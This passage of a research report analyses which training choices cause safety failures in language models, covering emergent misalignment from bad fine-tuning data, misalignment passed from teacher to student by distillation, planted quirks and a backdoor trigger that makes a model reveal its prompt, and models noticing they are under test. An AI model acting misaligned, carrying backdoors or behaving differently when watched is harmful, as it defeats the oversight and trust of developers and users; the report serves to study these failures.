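These figures describe unusual scenarios. The models hardly ever misbehaved at first, so the researchers changed the scenarios until the models did. To avoid favouring any feature, they tested each change on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. Some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, also recognised that they were in a test. The regression leaves out interactions between features, so it can't show whether a threat matters more when the goals conflict.

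The study measured causes in the environment rather than in training, but anyone who attributes behaviour to training has to account for them. A training choice that appears to reduce bad behaviour in one scenario may only have changed how the model reacts to one feature of that scenario. Testing every trained model on the same random mixture of scenarios would show whether the reduction holds more broadly.

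### What each method has to concede

Sensitivity analysis requires repeated training runs, and chance limits how much any set of training choices can explain. If half the variance between models comes from random seeds, even a perfect account of the training choices can explain only the other half.

Chance affects ablation more, because ablation often relies on a single pair of runs. In the example, a high learning rate lowers the misaligned-answer rate on harmless data by 4 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the ablation would get the direction of the effect wrong 24% of the time. With four seeds per setting, it would still be wrong 8% of the time. A factorial design gets more information from the same number of runs, but it also needs repeats.

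Influence scores usually describe one trained model. If that model is unusually harmful because of its seed, its top-ranked training examples will still look like the cause. Retraining without them may then seem to work only because the new seed produces a less harmful model. The comparison with random deletions therefore needs several seeds. In the refusal experiment described earlier, deleting the supposedly harmful examples and deleting random ones gave scores only 2 points apart, a gap that seeds alone could produce. Rewriting examples to teach compliance lowered the score by 46 points, about five times the widest gap between seeds in the Llama and Mistral experiments above.

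A difference of a few points may be due to the random seed alone, but seeds can't explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety in all four combinations of those two open models and two datasets.

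## Which training choices have been found to change safety behaviour

Some differences between models arise by chance, so only larger differences can be attributed to training choices. Researchers still disagree about whether a few choices drive safety behaviour or whether the effects depend on how choices combine. For validation loss, a few choices mostly dominated, namely the amount of Arabic text in one grid and the experts among Sengupta's five changes. There is less evidence for safety behaviour. Several studies vary two or more choices and score how the models behave, but most publish only averages or their best runs. Where a study prints a complete grid, the variance shares below are this report's rough calculations, which give every printed combination equal weight.

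### Learning schedules, training length and LoRA settings

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach a model a narrow bad habit without making it misaligned elsewhere. They varied the learning schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training. Every run used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others repeatedly raised and lowered it in one of three patterns. A judge model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

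A successful schedule would produce a run with both lower training loss and better alignment than another run. The largest alignment advantage of this kind was 14 points on 24 questions from a harmfulness benchmark but only 1.5 points on all 320, so most of the apparent success came from having too few questions. Across these runs, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84 on the 320 questions, so loss accounts for about 71% of the variance in alignment. On 200 everyday questions, the correlation was 0.51, or 26% of the variance.

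However, developers control training loss only indirectly, through the learning rate, the number of steps and the data. The finding therefore means that the schedule affects misalignment mainly through how thoroughly the model learns its bad examples, and a higher learning rate that lowers the loss could still make the model more misaligned. This also complicates comparisons between datasets, because a model may have learned one of them faster. In further runs with three models and six datasets, misalignment usually increased as the loss fell.

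This section does not estimate the schedule's share of the variance, because the scores of individual runs appear only as points on graphs. Even with those scores, estimating how the schedule interacts with the data or the model would require running the same schedules on a second dataset and a second model.

When the data are harmless, longer training can have the opposite effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets. They used LoRA ranks of 16 and 64, and applied LoRA either to two kinds of attention matrix or to all the linear layers. They trained every combination for five passes over the data, which made 80 runs. After each pass, they gave the model 1,840 harmful requests and counted the replies that Llama Guard 3, a safety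 classifier, flagged as unsafe.

Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell. At the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. A study that stopped after one pass would have measured many of these models when they were close to their most harmful.

The effects of LoRA rank and target layers remain unknown, although the runs that could be used to estimate them already exist. Vishnubhotla and colleagues plot only the mean and spread over the four LoRA configurations, and print results only for selected checkpoints. The 80 final scores would be enough to estimate roughly what share of the variance comes from rank and what share from target layers. Distinguishing the most complicated interactions from chance would also require runs with repeated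 seeds.

### What the data contain and how they are written

The format of bad training examples, as well as their content, affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. For example, they turned a question about favourite music into a request for a function that returns a favourite kind of music, and the function contained the same odd answer. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

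Li and colleagues conclude that examples in the form of advice cause more misalignment because they resemble the test questions more closely. They measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the training data in the original model's activations. Fine-tuned models tended to give less evil answers to prompts that were further away, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 models. They calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relation for individual prompts is probably weaker.

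Halving the rate is a large effect for a change that keeps the meaning the same, although rewriting advice as code also changes its length and style. The rates for each model and dataset appear only in a bar chart, so an exact share of the behaviour can't be attributed to the format either.

The best grids on emergent misalignment come from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They studied how a student model picks up misalignment from a teacher model, even when the student's training answers look harmless. They made each teacher by fine-tuning a model on bad answers from one topic (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Copies of the original model then learned from each teacher on 240 ordinary prompts, by one of three methods:

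- In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitated the teacher's answers, after a filter had removed the bad ones.
- In off-policy distillation, the student saw the same filtered answers but learned to match all the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next tokens.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.

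Combining 12 teachers, three methods and three base models gives 108 students. The outcome was the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over all 12 combinations of topic and task. For the students based on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the published averages give the following shares.

| Source of variance | Share (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| Teacher's task | 80% |
| Training method | 15% |
| Task combined with method | 5% |
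| Teacher's topic, alone or combined with method | Less than 1% |

The total leaves out the interaction between topic and task, which is shown only in heat maps. Students of tutoring teachers gave misaligned answers 48% of the time, compared with 18% for students of summarising teachers. Supervised fine-tuning passed on less misalignment (26%) than either kind of distillation (about 36%). The shares for the Llama students are similar: 83% for the task, 14% for the method and 3% for their interaction.

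The share of variance due to the bad data depends on which property of the data a study varies. The task explains most of the variance and the topic almost none, so a study that varied only the topic would have found that the training method explained about 95% of the variance.

In another grid, Askin and colleagues varied the prompts that the students trained on. They trained 24 students, all based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each combination of four misaligned teachers, three methods and two sets of prompts. This table shows the misaligned-answer rates, averaged over the teachers. The rate before training was 6.7%.

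| Method | 240 ordinary prompts | 7,500 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

By the same calculation, the choice of prompts explains 90% of the variance, the method 4%, the teacher 2% and all the interactions together 4%. The weaker transfer in students trained on mathematics problems probably comes from the prompts themselves rather than from less training, since those students had more and longer answers and about twice as many updates.

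The teacher's tiny share of the variance is misleading because all four teachers were misaligned. If half the students had learned from an aligned teacher instead, and their rate had stayed at 6.7% on both sets of prompts, the teacher would explain 68% of the variance, the prompts 16% and their interaction 16%. Askin and colleagues describe the data as a gate that controls how much of the teacher's misalignment gets through. That is an interaction between the teacher and the data, and it hardly shows in an experiment where every teacher is misaligned.

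They also separated the effect of the teacher from that of the model that wrote the training answers. In each of five small grids, two misaligned models were paired in every combination of teacher and writer, using the same prompts. In four grids, the teacher explained at least 92% of the variance in the students' rates, and the writer at most 2%. In the fifth, one model had learned bad tutoring in medicine and the other in finance. The writer explained 58% of the variance there, but the variance was very small, since the four students' rates differed by at most 5 points.

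### The model before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has tendencies. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from the data used for instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers). One such bias is the framing effect, as when a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The study has the design a safety study would need, although these biases aren't safety failures as such. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination. They scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

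Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point in space and tested whether grouping the points by pretraining or by instruction data gave tighter clusters. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, and they conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

The shares below are calculated from their tables. The calculation splits the variance for each of the 32 biases separately, then adds up the parts across biases. Averages over a few runs differ partly by chance, so it also subtracts the part of each effect that seeds alone would produce.

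| Source of variance | Share (own calculation) | Share without chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 12% | 54% |
| Instruction data | 6% | 28% |
| Interaction of the two | 4% | 18% |
| Seed | 78% | – |

The pretrained model affects biases about twice as much as the instruction data, which supports the paper's conclusion. But the random seed matters more than three times as much as everything else combined, so one could predict little about a single fine-tuned model's biases from its pretrained model and instruction data. The seed hardly affected general knowledge, with scores differing by at most two percentage points between models otherwise trained the same way.

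The biases also differed in ways the total doesn't show. The framing effect varied with the model, whichever instruction data was used, with average scores of 0.52 and 0.47 for the OLMo models and 0.11 and 0.13 for the T5 models. Negativity bias, which means giving too much weight to bad news, varied with the instruction data and was about −0.2 in both models after Tulu-2 and positive in both after Flan.

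The "pretraining" factor here covers architecture and size as well as data, because OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in all three. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping among six models that others had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, so the ranking isn't limited to one pair. But neither test shows which part of pretraining is responsible.

The starting model also changes what harmless fine-tuning does. For four of their datasets, Vishnubhotla and colleagues print the harmfulness rate of the checkpoint that was most accurate at its task:

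| Fine-tuning data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

Across all four datasets, the choice of dataset explains 37% of the variance and the choice of model explains 15%, with a remainder of 47%. But most of the dataset's share comes from the last two numbers in the bottom row and is due to a fault in the measure. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Without the multiple-choice dataset, the share explained by the choice of dataset falls to 1% and the model's share rises to 54%.

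The remainder is still 45% after this correction. It includes interactions, chance and differences in settings, because the best checkpoints could differ in rank, target layers and number of passes. Some of it looks like a real interaction. Fine-tuning on school mathematics made the smallest Llama slightly more harmful, but cut the smaller Qwen model's harmfulness rate by more than two thirds, from an unusually high starting level.

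The same paper tests SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA's changes to the weights after training to protect the model's safety behaviour. The most accurate checkpoint with SafeLoRA was less harmful than the most accurate one without it in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and more harmful in the other five. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested on one model will help another.

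Pretraining data can interact with fine-tuning data too, although the clearest evidence comes from an artificial language. Askin and colleagues pretrained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on tasks with two valid kinds of answer, one labelled "misaligned". They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained the models to give aligned answers, and then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers to a single task. When that task was easy, misaligned answers spread to 15–18% of the other cases, whatever the pretraining data. When it was hard, the spread rose from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned share in pretraining increased. Neither kind of answer is actually harmful, so this is evidence about how behaviour spreads, not about safety training.

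### Training methods that produce the same behaviour

A training choice can also have effects that no measure of behaviour detects. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to test auditing tools. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used two base models with about 1 billion weights and seven training methods. Six of the methods were three kinds of training (preference tuning, imitation of chat transcripts, and training on documents that contain the quirk), each done with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh worked the quirk into the original model's preference-tuning data. They made 61 models in total, including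 some repeats and variations.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the model versions trained to have the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirk with tools that read the models' activations. One of these tools, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

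The tools' success varied widely between versions that behaved nearly the same, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the quirk or the base model. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about the same in four. Models that had the quirk worked into their original training were usually among the hardest to interpret. Distillation made detection harder still. The oracle identified the quirk 41% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16% of the time in students that learned it from those models' outputs.

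Chance is unlikely to explain all of this, because three data orders gave similar results, although the researchers tried this only for the cake quirk, which the tools rarely detected anyway. The results don't give variance shares, because the scores for most versions appear only in charts. The researchers also excluded the document-trained submarine models, because some of them revealed the quirk too easily in ordinary output. Even complete scores would not separate the effect of a "method" from the effects of the learning rate and the amount of data needed to equalise the behaviour.

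If the method of training changes how a model represents a behaviour, attribution methods that rank training examples by a direction in the activations may work on one planted flaw but fail on another. Li and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model's own activations lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a sister model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

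### Data against hyperparameters

Properties of the data account for the largest shares in these grids, at 80% for the teacher's task and 90% for the prompts. These shares don't establish that data matters more for safety than hyperparameters do, because none of these studies reports a grid in which both vary. Jeha and colleagues reported such a grid for loss.

| Study | Treatment of hyperparameters | Data and models |
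|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Varied the schedule | One dataset and one model in the schedule test |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Varied rank and layers, but published averages and selected checkpoints | Five datasets, four models |
| Askin and colleagues | Tried six learning rates in the comparison of methods and published the best run | Twelve teachers, three models |
| Li and colleagues | Used one pass for insecure code and usually three for bad advice | Four datasets, six models in the main test |
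| Itzhak and colleagues | Tuned them on a knowledge test | Two instruction datasets, two models |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Adjusted them to equalise behaviour | Three quirks, two models |

Most of these designs increase the share of variance attributed to the data. Publishing only the best learning rate removes the variance that the learning rate causes, so whatever else varies gets a larger share. This also happened in Jeha and colleagues' grid when they kept only the best hyperparameters. Askin and colleagues do report that their results changed little between learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0003. This suggests that the learning rate matters less than the teacher's task within a sensible range, but that range excludes the lowest and highest of the six values they tried, and a customer who fine-tunes a model carelessly may well use a learning rate outside it.

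Conversely, the effect of a hyperparameter, such as the number of passes in the table, can be mistaken for an effect of the data. If models trained on bad advice become more misaligned than models trained on insecure code, their two extra passes may be part of the reason. This is plausible because, in Zhang and colleagues' results, models that learned bad examples more thoroughly were usually more misaligned.

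The evidence is mixed, but interactions between training choices appear to matter much more when the base model varies. They account for only about 5% of the variance in Askin and colleagues' grids, where the students share a base model and all the teachers are misaligned. When the base model varies, the figure is 45% for the harmless datasets, although chance inflates it. In the study of cognitive biases, which has repeated seeds, the interaction accounts for 18% of the variance that isn't due to chance. A developer who always starts from the same model may find that one or two properties of the data have most of the effect, while an auditor who compares models from several developers should expect combinations of choices to matter.

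A direct comparison could vary six factors, with two settings each: harmless or bad examples, advice or code format, learning rate, number of passes over the data, LoRA rank and base model. A balanced selection of 32 of the 64 combinations would separate all the single effects and pairwise interactions from one another. Training each combination with two seeds would take 64 runs. Askin and colleagues' LoRA runs for their misaligned models took 20 to 75 minutes each on one GPU, so the training would need at most 80 GPU-hours, or $160 at $2 per hour.

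## Whether small experiments reveal causes in the largest models

A 64-run study of fine-tuning would cost a developer little, but it would use small open models, and the developer wants to know about a much larger model that it will train only once. König and colleagues offer a framework for judging how far such evidence reaches. In symbols, their definition of the effect of a change a to a training recipe ψ on an outcome y is

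τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) the outcome without it, and E the average over random variation between runs. Nobody can afford to measure this directly at the largest scale, so researchers estimate something cheaper. König and colleagues sort the ways this can go wrong into four kinds of validity, borrowed from the social sciences:

- *Statistical validity* means that the estimate is reliable despite the limited number of runs.
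- *Internal validity* means that the change caused the difference, rather than something else that came with it.
- *External validity* means that the effect is the same for the recipe of interest as for the recipe in the study.
- *Construct validity* means that the change and the outcome in the study are the ones the question is about.

| Study design | Main threat |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis or ablation on small models | External: the effect may differ in a large model |
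| Fine-tuning in place of pretraining | Construct: the two may teach different things |
| Regression on models that others have published | Internal: training choices go together for other reasons |
| Influence scores from one model | Statistical and construct: the scores rest on approximations |
| Several experiments in one training run | Internal: the experiments may affect each other |

Sensitivity analysis and ablation on small models do well on statistical and internal validity, because researchers set the recipes themselves and can train each one with several seeds. External validity requires τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′), meaning that a training choice has the same effect in the large recipe ψ as in the small recipe ψ′. Small runs alone cannot test this, however many there are. By contrast, Google DeepMind's ablation of Gemini's later training stages used full-size models, so its results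 did not need to be extrapolated from a smaller scale, but it had few models to compare.

Influence scores are also computed from the model of interest. But the approximations they rely on, which work for linear and logistic regression, fail for large networks.

The second row of the table applies to most of the safety studies described so far, since they vary fine-tuning. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where researchers often use fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining. Fine-tuning usually repeats each example several times, whereas pretraining typically uses each document once, early on, and the model soon forgets it. Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overstate how much private text a pretrained model would leak. A LoRA study of bad medical advice could likewise overstate the danger of the same advice scattered through a pretraining corpus.

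### Effects that change with model size

A Sobol' index carries over to a bigger model under a slightly different condition from τ, because it is a ratio. Take the invented formula for the misaligned-answer rate again, Y = 20 + 8D + 2L + 4DL, where D is the data and L the learning rate. If every effect is half as large in the bigger model, the indices all stay the same even though the effects have changed. If only the effect of the data on its own is halved, the formula becomes 20 + 4D + 2L + 4DL. The variance then falls from 84 to 36, and the learning rate's total effect index rises from 0.24 to 0.56, although the terms containing L have not changed.

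The same range for a factor can also mean different things at different model sizes. Larger models usually need lower learning rates, so a range that is sensible for a small model may be far too high for a large one. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the learning rate as a multiple of the best value for each model size.

Small training runs have predicted the validation loss of large ones very well. König and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Small runs can also predict how datasets will rank when used to train larger models. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed results from RegMix, a project that trained 512 models on different mixtures of 17 kinds of text. Each model had 1 million weights, not counting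 those that represent individual tokens. A formula fitted to their losses ranked 64 mixtures in nearly the right order for models with 1 billion weights, with a rank correlation of 0.975.

Several groups report that predictions from small experiments hold only while the composition of the data stays the same. Conclusions about which dataset is better can also depend on training settings, especially the learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million weights on DCLM, a web dataset, and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better validation loss and benchmark scores at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. The learning rate affected such rankings more than batch size, weight decay or the amount of training did.

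One update of the weights is enough to show how this happens. With learning rate η, the update changes the validation loss by about

−aη + bη²

where a measures how well the training data push the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose that a = 3 and b = 10 for dataset A, and a = 2 and b = 4 for dataset B.

| Learning rate | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B | Better dataset |
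|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.029 | −0.020 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.16 | A |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.24 | B |
| Best rate for each dataset | −0.225 | −0.25 | B |

Wang and colleagues argue that the last row is the one that matters, because developers tune the learning rate to the data before a big run. Tuning every small model too would take many runs, so they propose training the small models with a tiny learning rate instead. They tested this on 23 data recipes, using a thirtieth of the usual rate or less. The ranking of recipes from models with 125 million weights correlated at more than 0.95 with the ranking from individually tuned models with 1 billion weights. At the usual rate, the two rankings disagreed badly.

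The method can fail, as in the invented example, where the tiny rate favours A and the tuned rates favour B. The case for it therefore rests on the experiments and on a proof for very wide, simple networks in which only the last layer learns. It is also poorly suited to safety attribution, because it removes the learning rate from the study, along with any interaction between the learning rate and the data. A model that has barely learned its bad examples may also show little misalignment, which tends to increase as a model learns such examples more thoroughly.

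The size of the differences between datasets probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies. RegMix's mixtures varied widely, whereas the two versions of DCLM differed only in how many duplicates they contained. Large differences are more likely to survive a change of learning rate or model size. Small ones are fragile even when model size stays the same, as Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*. They repeated three earlier studies of models' linguistic abilities with modest changes to the hyperparameters. These changes altered some conclusions and even reversed rankings of the models.

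### Behaviours that small models do not show

Validation loss changes smoothly as models grow, but some behaviours appear only above a certain size. Below that size every recipe scores zero, so the outcome has no variance and every first-order index is 0/0. Experiments on these smaller models therefore can't measure how much each factor matters in a model that can show the behaviour.

In practice, the variance in scores would be tiny rather than zero, which is worse because the software will still print sensitivity indices. Suppose small models misbehave on one prompt in a thousand, whatever their recipe, and the evaluator uses 400 prompts. About two thirds of the models will score zero, and most of the others will give a single bad answer. An analysis of these scores would attribute measurement noise to training choices. A score of zero also doesn't prove much about one model, since 400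 harmless answers are compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 0.7%.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) saw a threshold of this kind in a harmless skill. They replaced 0.09% of the pretraining data with synthetic school mathematics problems, in models of four sizes. The models with 546 million weights or more learned to reason through such problems, but the one with 179 million did not. Someone who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that the problems made no difference. Yet that model did learn a planted backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes a model reveal its prompt. The size above which small experiments become informative therefore depends on the behaviour.

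It sometimes helps to record the probability that a model gives to a fixed set of bad answers, as Luo and colleagues did to compute influence scores, instead of counting the bad answers it produces. That probability varies even among models that never misbehave. But a training choice could raise it from one in a billion to one in a million without affecting what any user sees. Before running a full study, it makes more sense to train models of several sizes with a few of the recipes most suspected of causing the behaviour, and find the smallest size that shows it clearly.

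### Regressions on published models

Developers have already trained many large models, and some publish how they made them. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open pretrained models with 11 million to 110 billion weights. They used regression trees to predict each model's scores on 12 benchmarks from its size, architecture and training data. Many developers don't disclose their data mixture, so Liu and colleagues also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted these into types such as web text, code and books.

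Model size and amount of training data were the most important features for predicting benchmark scores. Adding the other design choices cut the prediction error by a further 3–28%, depending on the benchmark. Models with more than about 20–25% code in their training data did better at programming but worse on tests of reasoning in ordinary language. In the result closest to safety, models that tended to write web-like text scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores also seem to fall and then rise again as models grow, so extrapolating from small models could get the direction wrong.

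These are associations, as Liu and colleagues stress, and they may be confounded. König and colleagues' main example of a confounder is calendar time. Newer models have newer architectures, but developers have also increasingly trained them on data that resemble the benchmarks. Suppose that such data add 10 points to a score and the architecture adds nothing. If 80% of the models with the new architecture used such data, and only 20% of the others did, the new architecture would appear to add (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6 points. Collecting more models of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the error. A regression could remove it by controlling for the use of benchmark-like data, but developers rarely disclose that use.

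Publication also introduces bias, because some developers test many versions of a model privately and release the best. This makes their training choices look better than they are.

Even without a hidden cause, correlated choices make the importance scores hard to read. Liu and colleagues use SHAP values, which apply the Shapley rule to a single prediction. A feature's SHAP value is the amount by which it moves the prediction for one model away from the average. Imagine that two design choices always go together, and that models with both score 10 points higher. A regression can fit the data equally well in any of these ways:

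| Fitted effect of choice 1 | Fitted effect of choice 2 | Which choice looks important |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Only the first |
| 0 | 10 | Only the second |
| 5 | 5 | Both, equally |

All three make the same predictions, so their accuracy can't show which is right. The way Liu and colleagues built their regressions pushes the result towards the first two rows. They added features one at a time, always taking the one that reduced the error most, and stopped when no feature helped. If two choices carry nearly the same information, then once one is added, the other doesn't reduce the error further and gets no SHAP value, even if it was the cause.

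Liu and colleagues ran experiments in which they pretrained models with 460 million weights on different data mixtures. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the share of web text rose, as the regression had suggested, but a second measure, based on the model's probabilities, was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. These experiments can establish causes only in small models, and the regression can't establish causes at all, though it covers large models. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because confounding in the regression and small model size in the experiments would have to skew the results in the same direction.

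### Many experiments in one training run

Researchers can also run experiments at full scale by building them into a training run that the developer has to pay for anyway. Some runs already contain accidental experiments. For example, a tokeniser's vocabulary has an arbitrary cut-off, so researchers can compare word pieces just above it, which have their own token, with those just below it, which don't.

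Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments at once while training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. In one, they leaked benchmark questions into the training text. Leaking a question four times raised accuracy on such questions by about 1 percentage point, and leaking it 144 times raised it by 19 points. In others, they added a backdoor, mathematics problems, and facts about invented people and things. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave the same qualitative results. The model was otherwise almost unaffected, with an accuracy of 55.15% on unrelated questions, compared with 55.51% for the same model trained without the experiments.

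The design is valid if the experiments are independent, meaning that each experiment's outcome has the same distribution whether it runs alone or together with any set of the others. In sensitivity analysis terms, there must be no interactions.

To check beforehand whether the experiments would interfere with each other, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training a partly trained model ten separate times, each time with the data from one experiment. They measured all ten outcomes each time, then did the same with all the experiments together. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another, although the test was not suitable for one of the ten. The test can detect interference, because when they used benchmarks instead, training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points.

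This is good evidence for those ten experiments, but it covers only 12 of the 1,024 possible combinations, counting the one with no experiments. It could also miss effects that take a long time to develop.

The larger problem for safety research is that combining several experiments in one training run requires that they don't interact, and a sensitivity analysis is supposed to measure interactions. The method suits narrow questions with separate outcomes, such as how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. It would not have helped OpenAI with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, where several changes acted on the same behaviour. Emergent misalignment is also hard to study this way, because it could affect the results of the other experiments. And a single run can't compare two learning rates, since every experiment in it shares the same one.

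### Causal models of data mixtures

Developers can also try to adjust what they learn from small runs to suit a larger one. Methods for choosing data mixtures are the most developed example. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, survey these methods and call one family of them "function fitting". In these methods, developers train small models on many mixtures, fit a function to the results and use it to choose a mixture for the large model.

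Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalMix*, did this with fine-tuning data and included safety among the outcomes. They divided the data for Tülu 3 into five domains: coding, instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and safety. They then fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion weights 512 times, each time on a random mixture of 100,000 examples. Their model of the results is roughly

performance ≈ g(x) + θ₁(x) log T₁ + … + θ₅(x) log T₅

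where T₁ to T₅ are the shares of the five domains and x describes the pool of available data, including its difficulty and writing quality. A positive θ means that a larger share of that domain would help. To estimate how the θs depend on x, Tang and colleagues used a causal forest, a random forest that looks for circumstances in which an effect is larger or smaller. They then chose mixtures for 800,000 examples and used them on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

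The paper credits its causal method with removing confounding, but the mixtures were drawn at random, without regard to the pool, so there was little confounding to remove. That design already justifies a causal reading for the small model. The causal forest's contribution is to adjust the mixture to the pool, and the evidence that it does this well is weak. The chosen version scored 0.17 on a measure of how well the estimated effects explain differences in performance, and the score fell below zero with most alternatives for its auxiliary prediction models.

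The 7-billion-weight model averaged 61.8 or 62.3 points with CausalMix, compared with 60.0 with equal shares of the five domains. The safety scores are less reassuring. This table compares two simplified methods with two ways of extracting a mixture from the forest. Higher scores are better.

| Method for choosing the mixture | Safety score, 0.5 billion weights | Safety score, 7 billion weights |
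|---|---|---|
| CausalMix, direct formula | 50.9 | 57.7 |
| CausalMix, search over candidates | 36.5 | 61.0 |
| Without the adjustment for confounding | 37.8 | 58.8 |
| Without the description of the pool | 36.4 | 56.9 |

The fitted model does not account for model size, so each method should have given the small and large models the same mixture. The direct formula's mixture scored 14 points higher on safety than the search's in the small model, but 3 points lower in the large one. A developer who chose between the mixtures by their safety in the small model would have picked the one that scored lower in the large model. Without a measure of variation between seeds, the 3-point loss could be chance, but the disappearance of a 14-point lead is harder to explain that way. This is only one comparison, but it is direct evidence that a safety ranking can change when the model grows and the data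 stay the same.

### Better-chosen mixtures

Tang and colleagues' formula has no terms for combinations of domains, and Mao and Du's results suggest that such terms matter. Mixtures need special treatment because the shares must add up to 1. Nobody can increase one share without reducing another, so the factors are never independent and the usual Sobol' decomposition doesn't apply. Mao and Du instead use a model that the statistician Henry Scheffé proposed in 1958 for experiments with mixtures:

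E(Y) = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the share of domain i, βᵢ is the predicted loss for that domain alone, and βᵢⱼ measures how far the predicted loss for a mixture of domains i and j departs from the weighted average of their separate losses. In the RegMix data, the coefficient for general web text combined with scientific papers is −2.62. The predicted loss for an equal mixture of the two is therefore 0.66 lower than the average of their separate losses (2.62 × 0.5 × 0.5).

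The four largest interactions each pair web text with another source: scientific papers, biomedical articles, legal opinions or code. Each of these four sources looks poor on its own but useful alongside web text. Including interactions also raised the rank correlation of predictions for the models with 1 billion weights from 0.88 to 0.975. Leaving interactions out to keep a small study simple may therefore make it less useful for larger models.

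Mao and Du also ask which mixtures are worth training on. RegMix drew them at random. An *I-optimal* design chooses them to minimise the average prediction variance over all mixtures. Their design balances this aim across two models, one with interactions and one without. Most of its runs use a single domain, or two domains in equal parts. Random designs of the same size had about 13 times its average prediction variance.

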